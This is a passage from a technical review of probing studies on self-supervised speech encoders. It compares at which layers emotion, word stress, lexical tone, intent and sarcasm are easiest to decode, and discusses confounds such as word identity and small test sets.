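To find out why accuracy falls, Li used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer with standard measures of pitch, loudness, spectrum and voice quality. This method finds the weighted sums of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. Similarity to the acoustic measures varied less across layers than similarity to MFCCs, and the encoder seemed to represent very little about voice quality, such as irregular vibration of the vocal folds. Similarity kept falling with depth in the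 fine-tuned models, but in the original model it began to rise again after the middle layers while emotion accuracy kept falling. A loss of acoustic detail therefore can't fully explain the decline in accuracy.

The thesis reports a score for every layer only in a related experiment, in which Li trained the encoder for transcription and emotion together and also gave the classifier separate acoustic features. Although this experiment did not probe a frozen model, the accuracy curve has the same shape, with 59.2% at layer 0, 64.4% at layer 6 and 51.9% at layer 12. By the 95% rule, the near-peak range runs from layer 3 to layer 10, which covers most of the network rather than a single middle layer.

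### Separating the words from the voice

Fixed sentences prevent the words from predicting the emotion, but they don't remove the words from the vectors. In *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026) showed how the remaining word information can mislead a classifier. They trained small networks on averaged vectors from WavLM and from emotion2vec, a model trained on emotional speech. On RAVDESS, the networks for both models did well with new speakers and only slightly worse when the sentence was new too.

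In a harder test, the researchers removed every training recording with the same sentence and emotion as the test recording. For example, to recognise anger in the sentence about dogs, the classifier had to learn anger from the sentence about kids, while every training recording about dogs expressed some other emotion. Both models did very poorly, and simple statistics of pitch and loudness did much better.

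This test shows that a classifier will use the words if they correlate with the emotion in its training data, as they nearly always do in real conversation. It doesn't prove that ordinary RAVDESS probes rely on words, because the test deliberately makes the sentence misleading.

In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) measured how well words alone predict emotion. He used MELD, the television dialogue on which Waheed and colleagues had obtained scores barely above guessing. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the recordings, frozen text encoders turned the transcripts into vectors, and a network with three hidden layers predicted one of seven emotions from them. He also trained the same kind of network on the outputs of frozen speech encoders. The scores below are weighted F1 on the development set, in percent. Unlike macro-F1, weighted F1 averages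 the classes' scores in proportion to class size.

| Encoder | Input | Layer 0 | Best score (layer) | Share of depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-2B | Speech | 38.9 | 48.9 (26 of 48) | 54% | 42.4 |
| wav2vec-BERT 2.0 | Speech | 30.9 | 48.0 (14 of 24) | 58% | 38.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned for emotion | Speech | 38.6 | 46.6 (14 of 24) | 58% | 42.8 |
| BERT-base | Transcript | 43.5 | 48.8 (10 of 12) | 83% | 48.0 |
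| BERT-large | Transcript | 44.8 | 51.0 (19 of 24) | 79% | 48.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Transcript | 44.0 | 47.5 (19 of 24) | 79% | 44.2 |
| DeBERTa | Transcript | 43.9 | 51.7 (19 of 24) | 79% | 47.4 |

On the test set, the best text system scored 51.5 and the best speech system 49.3. As a baseline, a classifier that always predicts "neutral" has a weighted F1 of $2p^2/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of neutral recordings. This is 33% when half of the recordings are neutral.

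The comparison doesn't separate voice from words, although Combei calls the speech system acoustic-only. The middle layers of a speech encoder also contain information about the words, so a probe on layer 26 of XLS-R may get part of its score from that information. The text system's result is easier to interpret because the system has no access to the voice. A transcript with errors is enough to match a probe on a large speech encoder. With human transcripts, the text system's score rose to 60.9, a much larger gain than the difference between the two systems.

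A text encoder receives words as input, while a speech encoder must first work them out from the sound, so the text encoders' later peaks don't mean that emotion in words must also peak late in a speech encoder. XLS-R's peak is also very broad, with near-peak performance from layer 18 to layer 40.

### Arousal, valence and dominance

In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) separated the words from the voice by replacing the voice. They trained a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model to predict arousal, valence and dominance in podcast recordings. In one version they trained only an output layer on the average of the last layer's frames, and in the other they also fine-tuned the transformer layers. They then transcribed the test recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral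 voice, so any emotion left in the synthetic speech had to come from the words.

| Test speech | Transformer layers | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) | Dominance (CCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Original | Frozen | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
| Synthetic | Fine-tuned | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Synthetic | Frozen | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

Without the original voice, the fine-tuned model could still predict valence to some extent, but it lost almost all ability to predict arousal and dominance. About one in three words in the transcripts was wrong, so 0.386 may understate how much the words can contribute.

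The researchers also synthesised simple sentences about air travel. The fine-tuned model gave sentences with negative words, such as "dreadful", an average valence of 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.565 for neutral words and 0.692 for positive ones. But it captured only some of the meaning, because negating a neutral sentence lowered the predicted valence to 0.450, while negating a negative sentence didn't raise it. In the training data, recordings with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings, so the model had probably learned to associate negation itself with low valence.

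These results suggest that probe accuracy for the three dimensions should peak at different depths. Arousal and dominance seem to depend on the voice, including its loudness and pitch, which are easiest to read in the early layers. Valence should peak later if a probe uses the words to predict it. Emotion categories combine these dimensions. Arousal helps separate anger from sadness, but separating anger from joy requires valence. A middle-layer peak for categories could therefore be a compromise between early and late cues.

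The frozen model's results complicate this prediction. It predicted valence well from real speech (0.592) but not at all from synthetic speech (0.015), so its valence predictions seem to have come from the voice. However, its output layer received only the last transformer layer's vectors, and Pasad and colleagues found that word information in wav2vec 2.0 weakens near the top. A probe on a middle layer might have used the words. The synthetic voice could also have shifted all the vectors out of the range the output layer had learned. Settling the question would take separate probes for arousal, valence and dominance at every layer of a frozen encoder.

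### How general the middle-layer peak is

Emotion categories are usually easiest to decode from the middle layers, across several languages and encoders, but the best layer varies widely. The broadest evidence comes from *Decoding Emotions* (Singh and Gupta, 2023), which tested eight versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on seven corpora in six languages, with different speakers for training and testing. Its probe applied a small network to each frame before averaging. The last column gives the median across all eight models.

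| Corpus | Language | Best layers in two 12-layer models | Best layers in six 24-layer models | Median share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESDD | Greek | 5 and 7 | 8–16 | 58% |
| CaFE | French | 2 and 7 | 7–13 | 46% |
| EmoDB | German | 3 and 4 | 7–15 | 38% |
| EMOVO | Italian | 5 and 6 | 9–16 | 50% |
| IEMOCAP | English | 4 and 6 | 7–22 | 46% |
| RAVDESS | English | 7 and 8 | 9–18 | 50% |
| ShEMO | Persian | 1 and 3 | 4–17 | 23% |

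Of the 56 combinations of model and corpus, 42 have their best layer in the middle third of the network, 11 below it and three above it. The best layer is never layer 0 or the last one. Persian is the clearest exception, peaking in the first third in seven of the eight models. Since there is only one Persian corpus, the cause could be the language, the recordings or the labelling.

Individual entries are unreliable because the test sets are small. EmoDB has only 535 recordings, about 107 of them for testing. Four models labelled all the test recordings correctly, so several layers may have tied for first place. The Greek and Italian corpora have six speakers each, so the test speech in each probably comes from one or two people.

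Singh and Gupta also report that the best single layer made 32% fewer errors on average than a learned mixture of all layers. They appear to have picked the best layer by its test score, which biases the comparison towards the single layer. Giordano and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their own comparison, but they found much smaller differences, from 2.6 points in favour of the single layer to 1.5 points in favour of the mixture.

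In their study, the best layer also shifted when only the label changed. They probed ten depths of three 24-layer encoders on the Italian recordings, always testing on new speakers. For the intended emotion, the best layer was 13 in XLS-R and HuBERT and 18 in WavLM. For the emotion that most listeners heard, it was 15 in XLS-R, 13 in HuBERT and 10 in WavLM. Because the best layer moved in opposite directions in XLS-R and WavLM, the shifts are more likely to come from scores that differ little between layers than from a real difference in depth between intended and perceived emotion.

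Emotion accuracy can peak at a much earlier layer when the vectors are converted into a limited set of tokens. *Analyzing Speech Unit Selection for Textless Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2024) reports the best accuracy, 66.1%, with tokens from layer 2 of HuBERT-Base, and a gradual decline in later layers. Tokens from deeper layers may mostly record which speech sound occurred and lose finer differences in how the speaker said it, which a probe on the full vectors could still use.

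The decline near the top also depends on the network's design. Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, replaced HuBERT's transformer layers with Mamba layers, which pass information along the recording step by step instead of using self-attention. They measured how similar each layer's vectors were to emotion2vec's. Similarity rose towards the middle and later layers in both designs, but the Mamba models had no noticeable drop at the end. This is only indirect evidence about emotion, because emotion2vec's vectors also contain information about the words.

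Emotion probes may peak at similar layers in two languages without transferring well between them. *A Layer-Anchoring Strategy for Enhancing Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024) found that corresponding layers of WavLM and Whisper produced broadly similar vectors for podcasts in two languages. But *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Han, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that a linear probe trained on one language performed much worse on another. The probe distinguished anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, so guessing gives 25%. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results with a fuller acoustic analysis.

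| Frozen wav2vec 2.0-Base model | Trained and tested on its own language | Trained on its own language, tested on the other | Trained and tested on the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% (German) | 98.5% (German) |
| German | 98.9% | 52.2% (Chinese) | 84.2% (Chinese) |

Accuracy recovered when the researchers retrained the probe on the other language, although the encoder had never been trained on that language. As with accent in read and spontaneous German, only the probe's decision boundaries had failed to transfer. People handled the change of language better than the probe did. Chinese listeners who had never learned German identified 73.3% of the emotions in German speech, compared with 79.5% in Chinese speech.

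Han and colleagues suggest that transfer is harder because the encoders convert sound into language-specific information about words. The choice of corpora could also explain the difficulty. All the German recordings come from one professional actor, so the probe that scored 98.9% had already been trained on his performances of each emotion. Moving to the Chinese corpus changed the speakers and recording conditions as well as the language.

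## Word stress and pitch accent

In the studies below, stress means the emphasis on one syllable of a word, not psychological strain. The English word "record" is a noun when stressed on the first syllable (REcord) and a verb when stressed on the second (reCORD). Speakers usually make a stressed syllable longer, louder and higher in pitch, and often weaken the vowels of unstressed ones.

The term "pitch accent" has two meanings. In English, it is a pitch movement that makes a word stand out in its phrase, as "red" does in "I wanted the red one, not the blue one". The speaker decides where to put it, so a word can have an accent in one sentence and none in the next. In Japanese, pitch accent is part of the word, so "ame" means rain with an accent on its first vowel and candy without one. Mandarin uses the pitch of individual syllables to distinguish words, which linguists call lexical tone.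 The syllable "ma" means mother with a high, level tone and horse with a low, dipping one.

All of these properties are relative. A syllable is stressed relative to its neighbours, and a tone is high relative to the speaker's usual pitch. These properties should therefore be easier to decode after several transformer layers have combined information from many frames. But the same layers also make words easier to recognise, so a probe's score may rise only because it can predict the stress from the word, as may have happened for Waheed and colleagues.

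### Peaks in English and Mandarin

*A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (de la Fuente and Jurafsky, 2024) compares the two languages using two 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models, one trained on about 960 hours of English and the other on a similar amount of Mandarin. The English data were 7.5 hours of conversation labelled for stress and pitch accent. For Mandarin, 50 people read 120 sentences each. At every layer, a linear probe predicted a syllable's stress, accent or tone from a single frame. A fifth of the speakers appeared only in the test set.

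In the English model, stress peaked at layer 8 and pitch accent at layer 9. Tone peaked at layer 8 of the Mandarin model. De la Fuente and Jurafsky place these peaks in the middle third of the network, although layer 8 is the last layer in that third and layer 9 is just above it. HuBERT and WavLM gave similar curves, with a smaller drop in the last few layers.

The two models scored about the same on every task at layer 0. Through the transformer layers, each model improved more on the language it was trained on. The English model still identified Mandarin tones fairly well, but its accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell steeply. Training on a language therefore seems to change how the encoder combines frames more than how it measures the sound within each frame.

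In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage for Mandarin tones with a wider set of models. Those trained on Mandarin, Cantonese or Vietnamese did better than those trained on English or French. For Vietnamese tones, however, the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one, and only the Cantonese model did slightly better than both. Training on one tone language evidently doesn't help with every other. Vietnamese tones also depend on voice quality, such as creakiness, which matters less in Mandarin.

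### Better tone scores where pitch is harder to read

De la Fuente and Jurafsky also trained a linear regression at each layer to predict a frame's pitch in hertz. The regression did worst at layer 7 in both models, apart from an odd drop at layer 11 of the English one. The probes for stress, accent and tone did best just after layer 7. If these probes simply relied on a copy of the pitch curve, they should have done worse where pitch was harder to predict.

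The researchers conclude that the middle layers represent categories more abstract than the pitch curve. A man and a woman can both say a syllable with a rising tone but have no pitch values in common. For a probe to recognise the tone in both voices, the encoder must represent the two recordings similarly in some way that doesn't depend on their pitch in hertz.

But this doesn't require the encoder to discard the pitch curve. In the middle layers that Tanibata and colleagues probed, pitch relative to the speaker's median stayed easy to decode, while pitch in hertz became harder to decode. So tone probes could still rely on a pitch curve adjusted to the speaker. Stress probes could also use loudness, length and vowel quality.

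Word recognition could also explain the rise. Fine-tuning for transcription improved stress and tone scores in the last four layers and moved the peaks to layer 9 for stress and layer 10 for tone, although some of the tone probes didn't fully converge. Pitch accent, which depends less on the word, improved less. De la Fuente and Jurafsky attribute the improvement to better encoding of word identity but acknowledge that their experiments didn't control for word identity. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped with tone in Mandarin and Vietnamese models but hurt in an English one, where tone doesn't help to identify words.

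The Mandarin labels in the 2024 comparison make this shortcut especially effective because they come from the dictionary pronunciation of each character. In speech, the first of two dipping tones in a row becomes a rising tone, but the label stays the same. On such syllables, a probe can match the label by recognising the word, but not by correctly detecting the spoken tone.

### Stress in five languages

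In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) compared five languages in one encoder, the 24-layer multilingual XLS-R. Stress position varies from word to word in Dutch, English and German. Stress nearly always falls on the second-to-last syllable in Polish and on the first in Hungarian. The study used two-syllable words from short sentences that volunteers read aloud, and averaged the frames of each vowel into one vector. The probes were small neural networks, trained separately for each language.

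Layer 17 gave the best results in every language. The researchers tested only layers 5, 11, 17 and 23, so the true peak could be anywhere between layers 12 and 22. They plot the scores without listing the values, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TN$ is the number of unstressed vowels that the probe labelled correctly, and the other symbols mean the same as in the F1 score. Perfect predictions give 1 and guessing gives 0.

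Even with this measure, a probe can score well without detecting stress. Suppose it calls the first vowel of every word stressed and the second unstressed. If a share $p$ of the words have stress on the first syllable, the score is $p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$:

| Language | Two-syllable words | Stress on first syllable | MCC from syllable position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 158,000 | 75% | 0.50 |
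| English | 523,000 | 82% | 0.64 |
| German | 265,000 | 84% | 0.68 |
| Polish | 321,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hungarian | 105,000 | 100% | 1.00 |

In Polish and Hungarian, a syllable's position in the word determines whether it is stressed, so a probe could predict stress from word boundaries, as Bentum and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with acoustic features makes it more likely that the probe relied on position. Length, loudness, pitch and other measurements of the vowel predicted stress poorly in Polish and Hungarian, yet the layer 17 probe did about as well in these languages as in the other three. The comparison is uneven, though, because the acoustic classifiers were simpler and had no information about neighbouring syllables.

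Probes did substantially worse on languages they had not been trained on. The drop was smallest at layer 23, which also gave the best scores across languages. Bentum and colleagues compared the probes by how well each did on all five languages, and found that the main division was between fixed-stress and variable-stress languages. They take this as evidence that the encoder represents the two kinds of stress differently. But a probe trained on Hungarian only had to separate first vowels from second ones, so the labels alone could create this division.

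### Testing whether the probe recognises the word

To prevent probes from memorising words, Shen and colleagues divided their Mandarin data so that no sequence of speech sounds appeared in both training and testing. If "ma" was in the test set, the probe had never been trained on "ma" with any tone. Even so, probes on every layer of every speech model beat linear classifiers trained on pitch curves or MFCCs. BERT, a text model, did worse than both kinds of classifier, so the written words alone gave relatively little help. This is strong evidence that the probes detect tone in the sound, though it doesn't show which features of the sound they use.

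Another control uses minimal pairs, pairs of words that differ only in the property being tested. Tanibata and colleagues trained small neural networks on 15 English noun–verb pairs such as "permit", read by ten speakers, and tested them on new speakers. Stress classification peaked at layer 7 of HuBERT-Base, with a macro-F1 of about 0.87, and at layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0-Base, with 0.88. Recognising the word "permit" doesn't help, because half of its recordings stress the first syllable and half stress the second.

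However, the same 15 pairs were in both the training and test data. Each of the 30 pronunciations had 20 recordings, about 16 of them for training, so the probe could have learned each pronunciation separately rather than what stressed syllables have in common. Testing the probe on pairs left out of training would have checked for this.

Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), who created these recordings, avoided the problem in *Prosodic ABX* by not training a probe. In their test, A and B are the two members of a minimal pair from one speaker, and X is the same word as A, spoken by someone else. The encoder passes if its vectors for X are closer to those for A than to those for B, after an alignment step that allows for differences in timing. The words are cut out of their sentences first, so the context can't reveal whether "permit" is a noun or a verb.

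At their best layers, all 17 encoders had error rates far below the 50% expected from guessing. On English stress, even the worst encoder made fewer errors than native listeners (26% against 29%). Listeners did better than the best encoder on Japanese pitch accent (9% against 19%) and Mandarin tone (2% against 5%). The comparison slightly favours the encoders because Sun and colleagues picked each one's best layer by its test score. The best layer overall was layer 15 of a HuBERT-Large model trained on Chinese, which was within 0.4 percentage points of the top result in all three languages.

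Repeating the Japanese test with the words left in identical sentences lowered the error rate by a median of 9.4 points, with larger gains in deeper layers. The surrounding words couldn't reveal the answer because they were the same for both words in a pair. The gain could come from comparing a word's pitch with that of its neighbours. Isolated words are also unlike the speech the encoders were trained on, which may have worsened the original results.

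These peaks can be compared with those from studies without minimal pairs:

| Study | Property | Encoder | Best layer (share of depth) | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and Jurafsky | English stress | wav2vec 2.0-Base | 8 (67%) | No |
| Same | Mandarin tone | Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 | 8 (67%) | No |
| Bentum and colleagues | Stress in five languages | XLS-R | 17 (71%), of four tested | No |
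| Tanibata and colleagues | English stress | HuBERT-Base | 7 (58%) | Yes |
| Same | English stress | wav2vec 2.0-Base | 8 (67%) | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Stress, pitch accent and tone | HuBERT-Large, trained on Chinese | 15 (63%) | Yes |

In wav2vec 2.0-Base, probing scores for English stress peak at layer 8 with or without minimal pairs, so word identity isn't needed to explain a peak at this depth. Word identity could still have raised scores in the studies that didn't control for it.

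Stress is hard to detect in the last layers. Tanibata and colleagues' score for wav2vec 2.0 fell to 0.64 in the top two layers. In *Analyzing Whisper's Representation Learning of Prosodic Stress Patterns*, Sohn, Dalawella and colleagues examined only the last layer of Whisper's decoder, before and after the model was trained to mark stress. They used the silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 when recordings don't form groups and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate. Before training on stress, recordings of minimal pairs scored 0.059 when grouped by word and 0.006 when grouped by stress pattern. Training on word stress raised the score for stress pattern to 0.200.

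### Stressed syllables and weakened vowels

Minimal pairs keep the word the same, but the vowels can still differ. The first vowel of "project" is weaker in the verb than in the noun, so a probe can classify the stress correctly by detecting the weak vowel. In Sun and colleagues' test, both listeners and encoders did best on pairs with this kind of vowel difference.

*How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English* (Allouche, Asael and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can rely mainly on weakened vowels to classify stress, even when it is tested on words it wasn't trained on. The study trained a network directly on spectrograms instead of probing a speech encoder. The network learned from 201 words with only one possible stress pattern and reached 92% accuracy on 24 new words and 88% on 25 minimal pairs. But on five pairs whose unstressed vowels usually stay full, including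 "import" and "insult", its average accuracy fell to chance. None of the encoder studies above gives a layer curve for such pairs alone, so their English peaks could partly reflect vowel quality.

*The Processing of Stress in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence against a pure vowel explanation. Its stress classifiers for wav2vec 2.0 worked to some extent on a vowel missing from their training data, so they had learned something that different stressed vowels share. The exception was the convolutional output, where stress was represented differently for each vowel and the classifiers did no better than with acoustic features. Classifiers on the transformer layers did worse without the surrounding speech, as one would expect if these layers compare a syllable with its neighbours.

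### Emphasis within a sentence

Emphasis on whole words is a cleaner control because two people can emphasize different words in the same sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which software had rated each word's emphasis on a three-level scale, based on its pitch, loudness and length. Giving every word its most common rating was 62.0% accurate. The best linear probe on a text model reached 66.9%, and a linear probe on Whisper-large-v3's encoder reached 78.7%. In all the speech models they tested, linear probes did best between 54% and 72% of the way up the layers.

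They then compared 143 test recordings with other people's readings of the same texts. A larger classifier using Whisper's vectors matched the ratings for the recording it was given on 80.3% of words and those for the other person's recording on 65.8%. The ratings for the two recordings matched each other on 64.2%. Since the words were identical, the difference between the classifier's two scores must come from the voice. The ratings are calculated from the sound, so the late peak also shows that a purely acoustic property can be easiest to decode from layers well above the input.

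In *WHISTRESS*, Yosha, Shteyman and Adi (2025) found a similar peak in the 12-layer Whisper-small when detecting emphasised words in synthetic speech. F1 was 0.693 at layer 3, 0.845 at layer 6, 0.909 at layer 9 and 0.884 at layer 12, even though pitch and loudness became harder to predict in the deeper encoder layers. Their classifier had about seven million parameters and also received the decoder's vectors, so it had access to the words. Knowing the words would by itself help a lot in one of their corpora of real speech, where about 20,000 of the 50,000 words are unemphasised and come from a set of only about 100 different words.

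## Sarcasm and intent

The intent of "turn on the lights" is clear from the words, however the speaker says them. "Great, more rain" could be sincere or sarcastic, and a listener may need to hear the voice to tell which. A speech probe can use the words in both cases, so its score means little without a text-only baseline. On the usual intent test, that baseline is so accurate that the speech may add nothing. The voice also seems to matter for sarcasm, but hardly any studies have compared layers.

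### Commands with fixed wording

Many studies of intent use Fluent Speech Commands, which Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*. They asked employees of Fluent.ai, a speech technology company, how they might phrase commands for a smart home or a voice assistant. This produced 248 fixed phrases, such as "put on the music". Each recording has labels for an action, an object and a location, and each of the 31 combinations that occur is treated as one intent.

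According to *End-to-End Neural Transformer Based Spoken Language Understanding* (2020), the training set has 23,132 recordings from 77 speakers, and the test set has 10 speakers. The training set has about 93 recordings of each phrase, so a classifier can learn to recognise each phrase and match it to an intent without any information about what the words mean.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately recordings could be labelled from their words alone. They reduced each transcript to a bag of words, a list of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. The list ignores word order and doesn't indicate that "lamp" and "light" have similar meanings. A decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, labelled 100% of the test recordings correctly from these lists.

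They also used two harder data splits from *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (Arora, Ostapenko et al., 2021). One tests on new speakers and the other on new phrasings, with as little overlap as possible in word sequences. Speech systems that were within 1% of each other on the original test sets differed by up to 10% on the new ones.

The bag of words again reached 100% on the speaker split, as expected, since it does not use the voice. Choi and colleagues plot their other scores without listing the values, but the bag of words matched or beat the speech encoders in nearly every comparison. The comparisons included Snips SmartLights, a smaller corpus with 1,660 recordings and six intents. The best speech encoder was WavLM-Large, at layer 21 of 24.

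The decision tree result shows that a classifier can get a perfect score on Fluent Speech Commands without any information about meaning. High accuracy at layer 21 is therefore no evidence that layer 21 represents meaning. The result doesn't prove that the encoders lack this information, because the decision tree worked from correct transcripts, whereas words in speech can be unclear, and it was a different kind of classifier from the linear probes on the encoders.

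### Why intent peaks where words do

A linear probe on averaged vectors is itself close to a bag-of-words classifier. If word $v$ takes up a share $f_v$ of the frames, and those frames have the average vector $m_v$, the probe's score for intent $c$ is

$$w_c^\top \bar{h} + b_c = \sum_v f_v\,\left(w_c^\top m_v\right) + b_c$$

Each word adds to or subtracts from the score of each intent, in proportion to how long it lasts. "Kitchen" raises every intent located in the kitchen. The probe works best at the layer where the vectors $m_v$ of different words are easiest to separate, so intent should peak where word identity does. (Self-attention complicates this a little, because it makes a word's vector depend on the rest of the sentence.)

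In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) found that the best layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec for predicting the intent or scenario of a request was always among the top three for word identity. For each layer, she trained linear classifiers on averaged vectors to predict the intents in Fluent Speech Commands and the 18 scenarios in SLURP, a larger and more varied corpus of requests to a voice assistant. She used canonical correlation analysis to measure how closely each layer's vectors corresponded to word identity in audiobook recordings.

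The rank correlation between a layer's word-identity score and its task score averaged 0.90 across ten combinations of task and model, including transcription. For learned layer weights the correlation was only 0.66, even though the weights were trained on the task itself. A layer's correspondence with individual speech sounds poorly predicted its scores on intent and scenario.

Her results also help explain why encoders differ. In Whisper's encoder, word identity becomes steadily easier to read up to the last layer, where Waheed and colleagues found the encoder's best intent score. In wav2vec 2.0, word identity becomes much harder to read near the top. Yang and colleagues measured intent accuracy of 58.3% with the last layer of wav2vec 2.0-Base and 92.4% with a learned mixture of all layers. For HuBERT-Base, which retains word information in higher layers, the figures were 95.9% and 98.3%.

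The depth at which intent information appears also depends on the classifier. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) compares a simple classifier for SLURP intents with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order. HuBERT and WavLM had most of their learned weight on the last layer with the simple classifier, but around the ninth with the LSTM. An LSTM can model sequences of sounds itself, so it may rely less on layers that already encode them. Learned weights are unreliable, though, and single-layer scores would test this explanation better.

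### Evidence of meaning beyond word identity

To compare sound with meaning, Choi and colleagues cut single words out of recordings and measured how similar their vectors were. In every layer of every encoder they tested, words that sounded alike, such as "dog" and "dig", had more similar vectors than synonyms did. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs, but their similarity rose and fell at much the same layers as the similarity between two recordings of the same word.

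This test has the same weakness as nearest-neighbour scores, and cutting out the words also removes any help from context.

Pasad found stronger evidence of meaning in whole sentences. She took 638 pairs of spoken sentences that people had rated for similarity in meaning, and compared the ratings with the similarity of the sentences' averaged vectors. Counting shared words gave a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings, and the best layers gave correlations at least 50% higher. Some of this gain may come from similar-sounding words, such as "play" and "playing", which a count of exact matches misses. Still, the result suggests that some layers represent more than a list of words.

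In the larger models, correspondence with word meaning peaked fairly distinctly at layer 11 of wav2vec 2.0-Large and layer 19 of HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large. Correspondence with word identity dipped slightly at those layers. A probe doesn't need the information about meaning to classify intent in Fluent Speech Commands, because the words alone determine the intent. Researchers could test whether a probe benefits from it by using a corpus in which the same words can express different intents.

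### Dialogue acts

A dialogue act is what someone does by speaking, such as asking, informing or promising. Delivery could matter more for dialogue acts than for commands, because "you're leaving" can be a statement or a question depending on its intonation. Layer-wise evidence is scarce. Waheed and colleagues measured the only curves from probes on single layers. These peak near the top of Whisper's encoder, but they don't separate words from intonation.

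Pasad adapted HuBERT-Base to classify 18 dialogue acts using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to selected layers and leaves the original weights frozen. When she adapted only one layer, the last layer (12) worked best, with a macro-F1 of 71.5, compared with 68.0 for a learned mixture of the unmodified layers. Adapting layers 1, 7, 11 and 12 together gave 75.7, slightly more than fine-tuning the whole encoder (74.8).

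She tried all 495 ways to pick four of the 12 layers and reported the best result on the development data, so the choice of those four means less than it seems to. Additions to all 12 layers scored 75.5. The layer where a change helps most need not be the one where dialogue acts are easiest to read. The last layers, for example, may benefit from adaptation because pretraining has specialised them for another task.

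Li and Lee encoded the first half of a conversation from DailyTalk, the corpus Waheed and colleagues used for their dialogue-act scores, and searched for the second half among 4,882 candidates by vector similarity. HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large did best in their middle to higher layers. Two halves of a conversation share a topic and many words, so this result again shows where the models encode content more than where they encode dialogue acts.

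### Sarcasm on television

MUStARD, the main English corpus for spoken sarcasm, has 690 short clips of scripted television dialogue. Exactly half are sarcastic (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026, *ProSarc*). This balance makes scores easy to interpret, but a classifier can score well in several ways without detecting sarcasm.

The length of a clip can help predict whether it is sarcastic. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sarcastic clips last 5.77 seconds on average and the others 4.45. Duration alone gives an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one.

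Another problem is that Sun and colleagues divide the clips into only 21 speaker groups. If some characters are sarcastic more often than others, recognising the character helps to predict sarcasm. Studio laughter could also reveal which clips are sarcastic. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) processed the audio of MUStARD++, an extended version with 1,202 clips, to suppress laughter and noise before they tested any model.

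*On the Utility of Self-Supervised Models for Prosody-Related Tasks* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2022) includes the sarcasm dataset MUStARD in its SUPERB-Prosody benchmark. The researchers froze 15 speech models, combined each model's layers using learned weights, averaged the result over time and trained a linear classifier on it. Twelve of the 15 models detected sarcasm better than plain frequency-band features did. HuBERT, WavLM and DistilHuBERT (a small network trained to imitate HuBERT) also beat the best earlier result from audio. The paper plots the individual sarcasm scores but doesn't list them.

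Even the plain features did better than RoBERTa, a text model the researchers fine-tuned on the transcripts. They conclude that sarcasm detection needs acoustic information beyond the words. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show that the extra information was the speaker's delivery. An average of frequency-band energies also describes the speaker, the room and any laughter, and the same speakers were in the training and test data. In addition, about 550 training clips are very few for fine-tuning a text model.

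The researchers measured each layer's importance by multiplying its learned weight by the typical size of its vectors. For sarcasm, importance was spread smoothly over the layers. They took this to mean that the task needs both the acoustic information in early layers and the content in later ones. But if the weights started out equal, as they usually do, a smooth spread may also mean that training hardly changed them. The sarcasm classifiers trained for only 3,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the other tasks.

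A second experiment avoided learned weights by feeding the classifier just three layers at a time:

| Encoder | Layers 0, 1 and 12 (F1, %) | Layers 10, 11 and 12 (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0-Base | 70.6 | 66.3 |
| HuBERT-Base | 72.0 | 70.0 |

Early layers seem to add something that the top three layers lack. For accuracies around 70% on 690 clips, the margin of error is about ±3.4 points, and the margin for F1 is similar. HuBERT's difference could therefore easily be chance, and wav2vec 2.0's is only suggestive. The early layers could also have contributed information about the speaker's identity, which is easiest to decode from those layers.

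Of the studies covered here, only this one and the one by Waheed and colleagues compare layers for sarcasm. Waheed's study found no consistent best layer, and neither study supports a peak at any depth.

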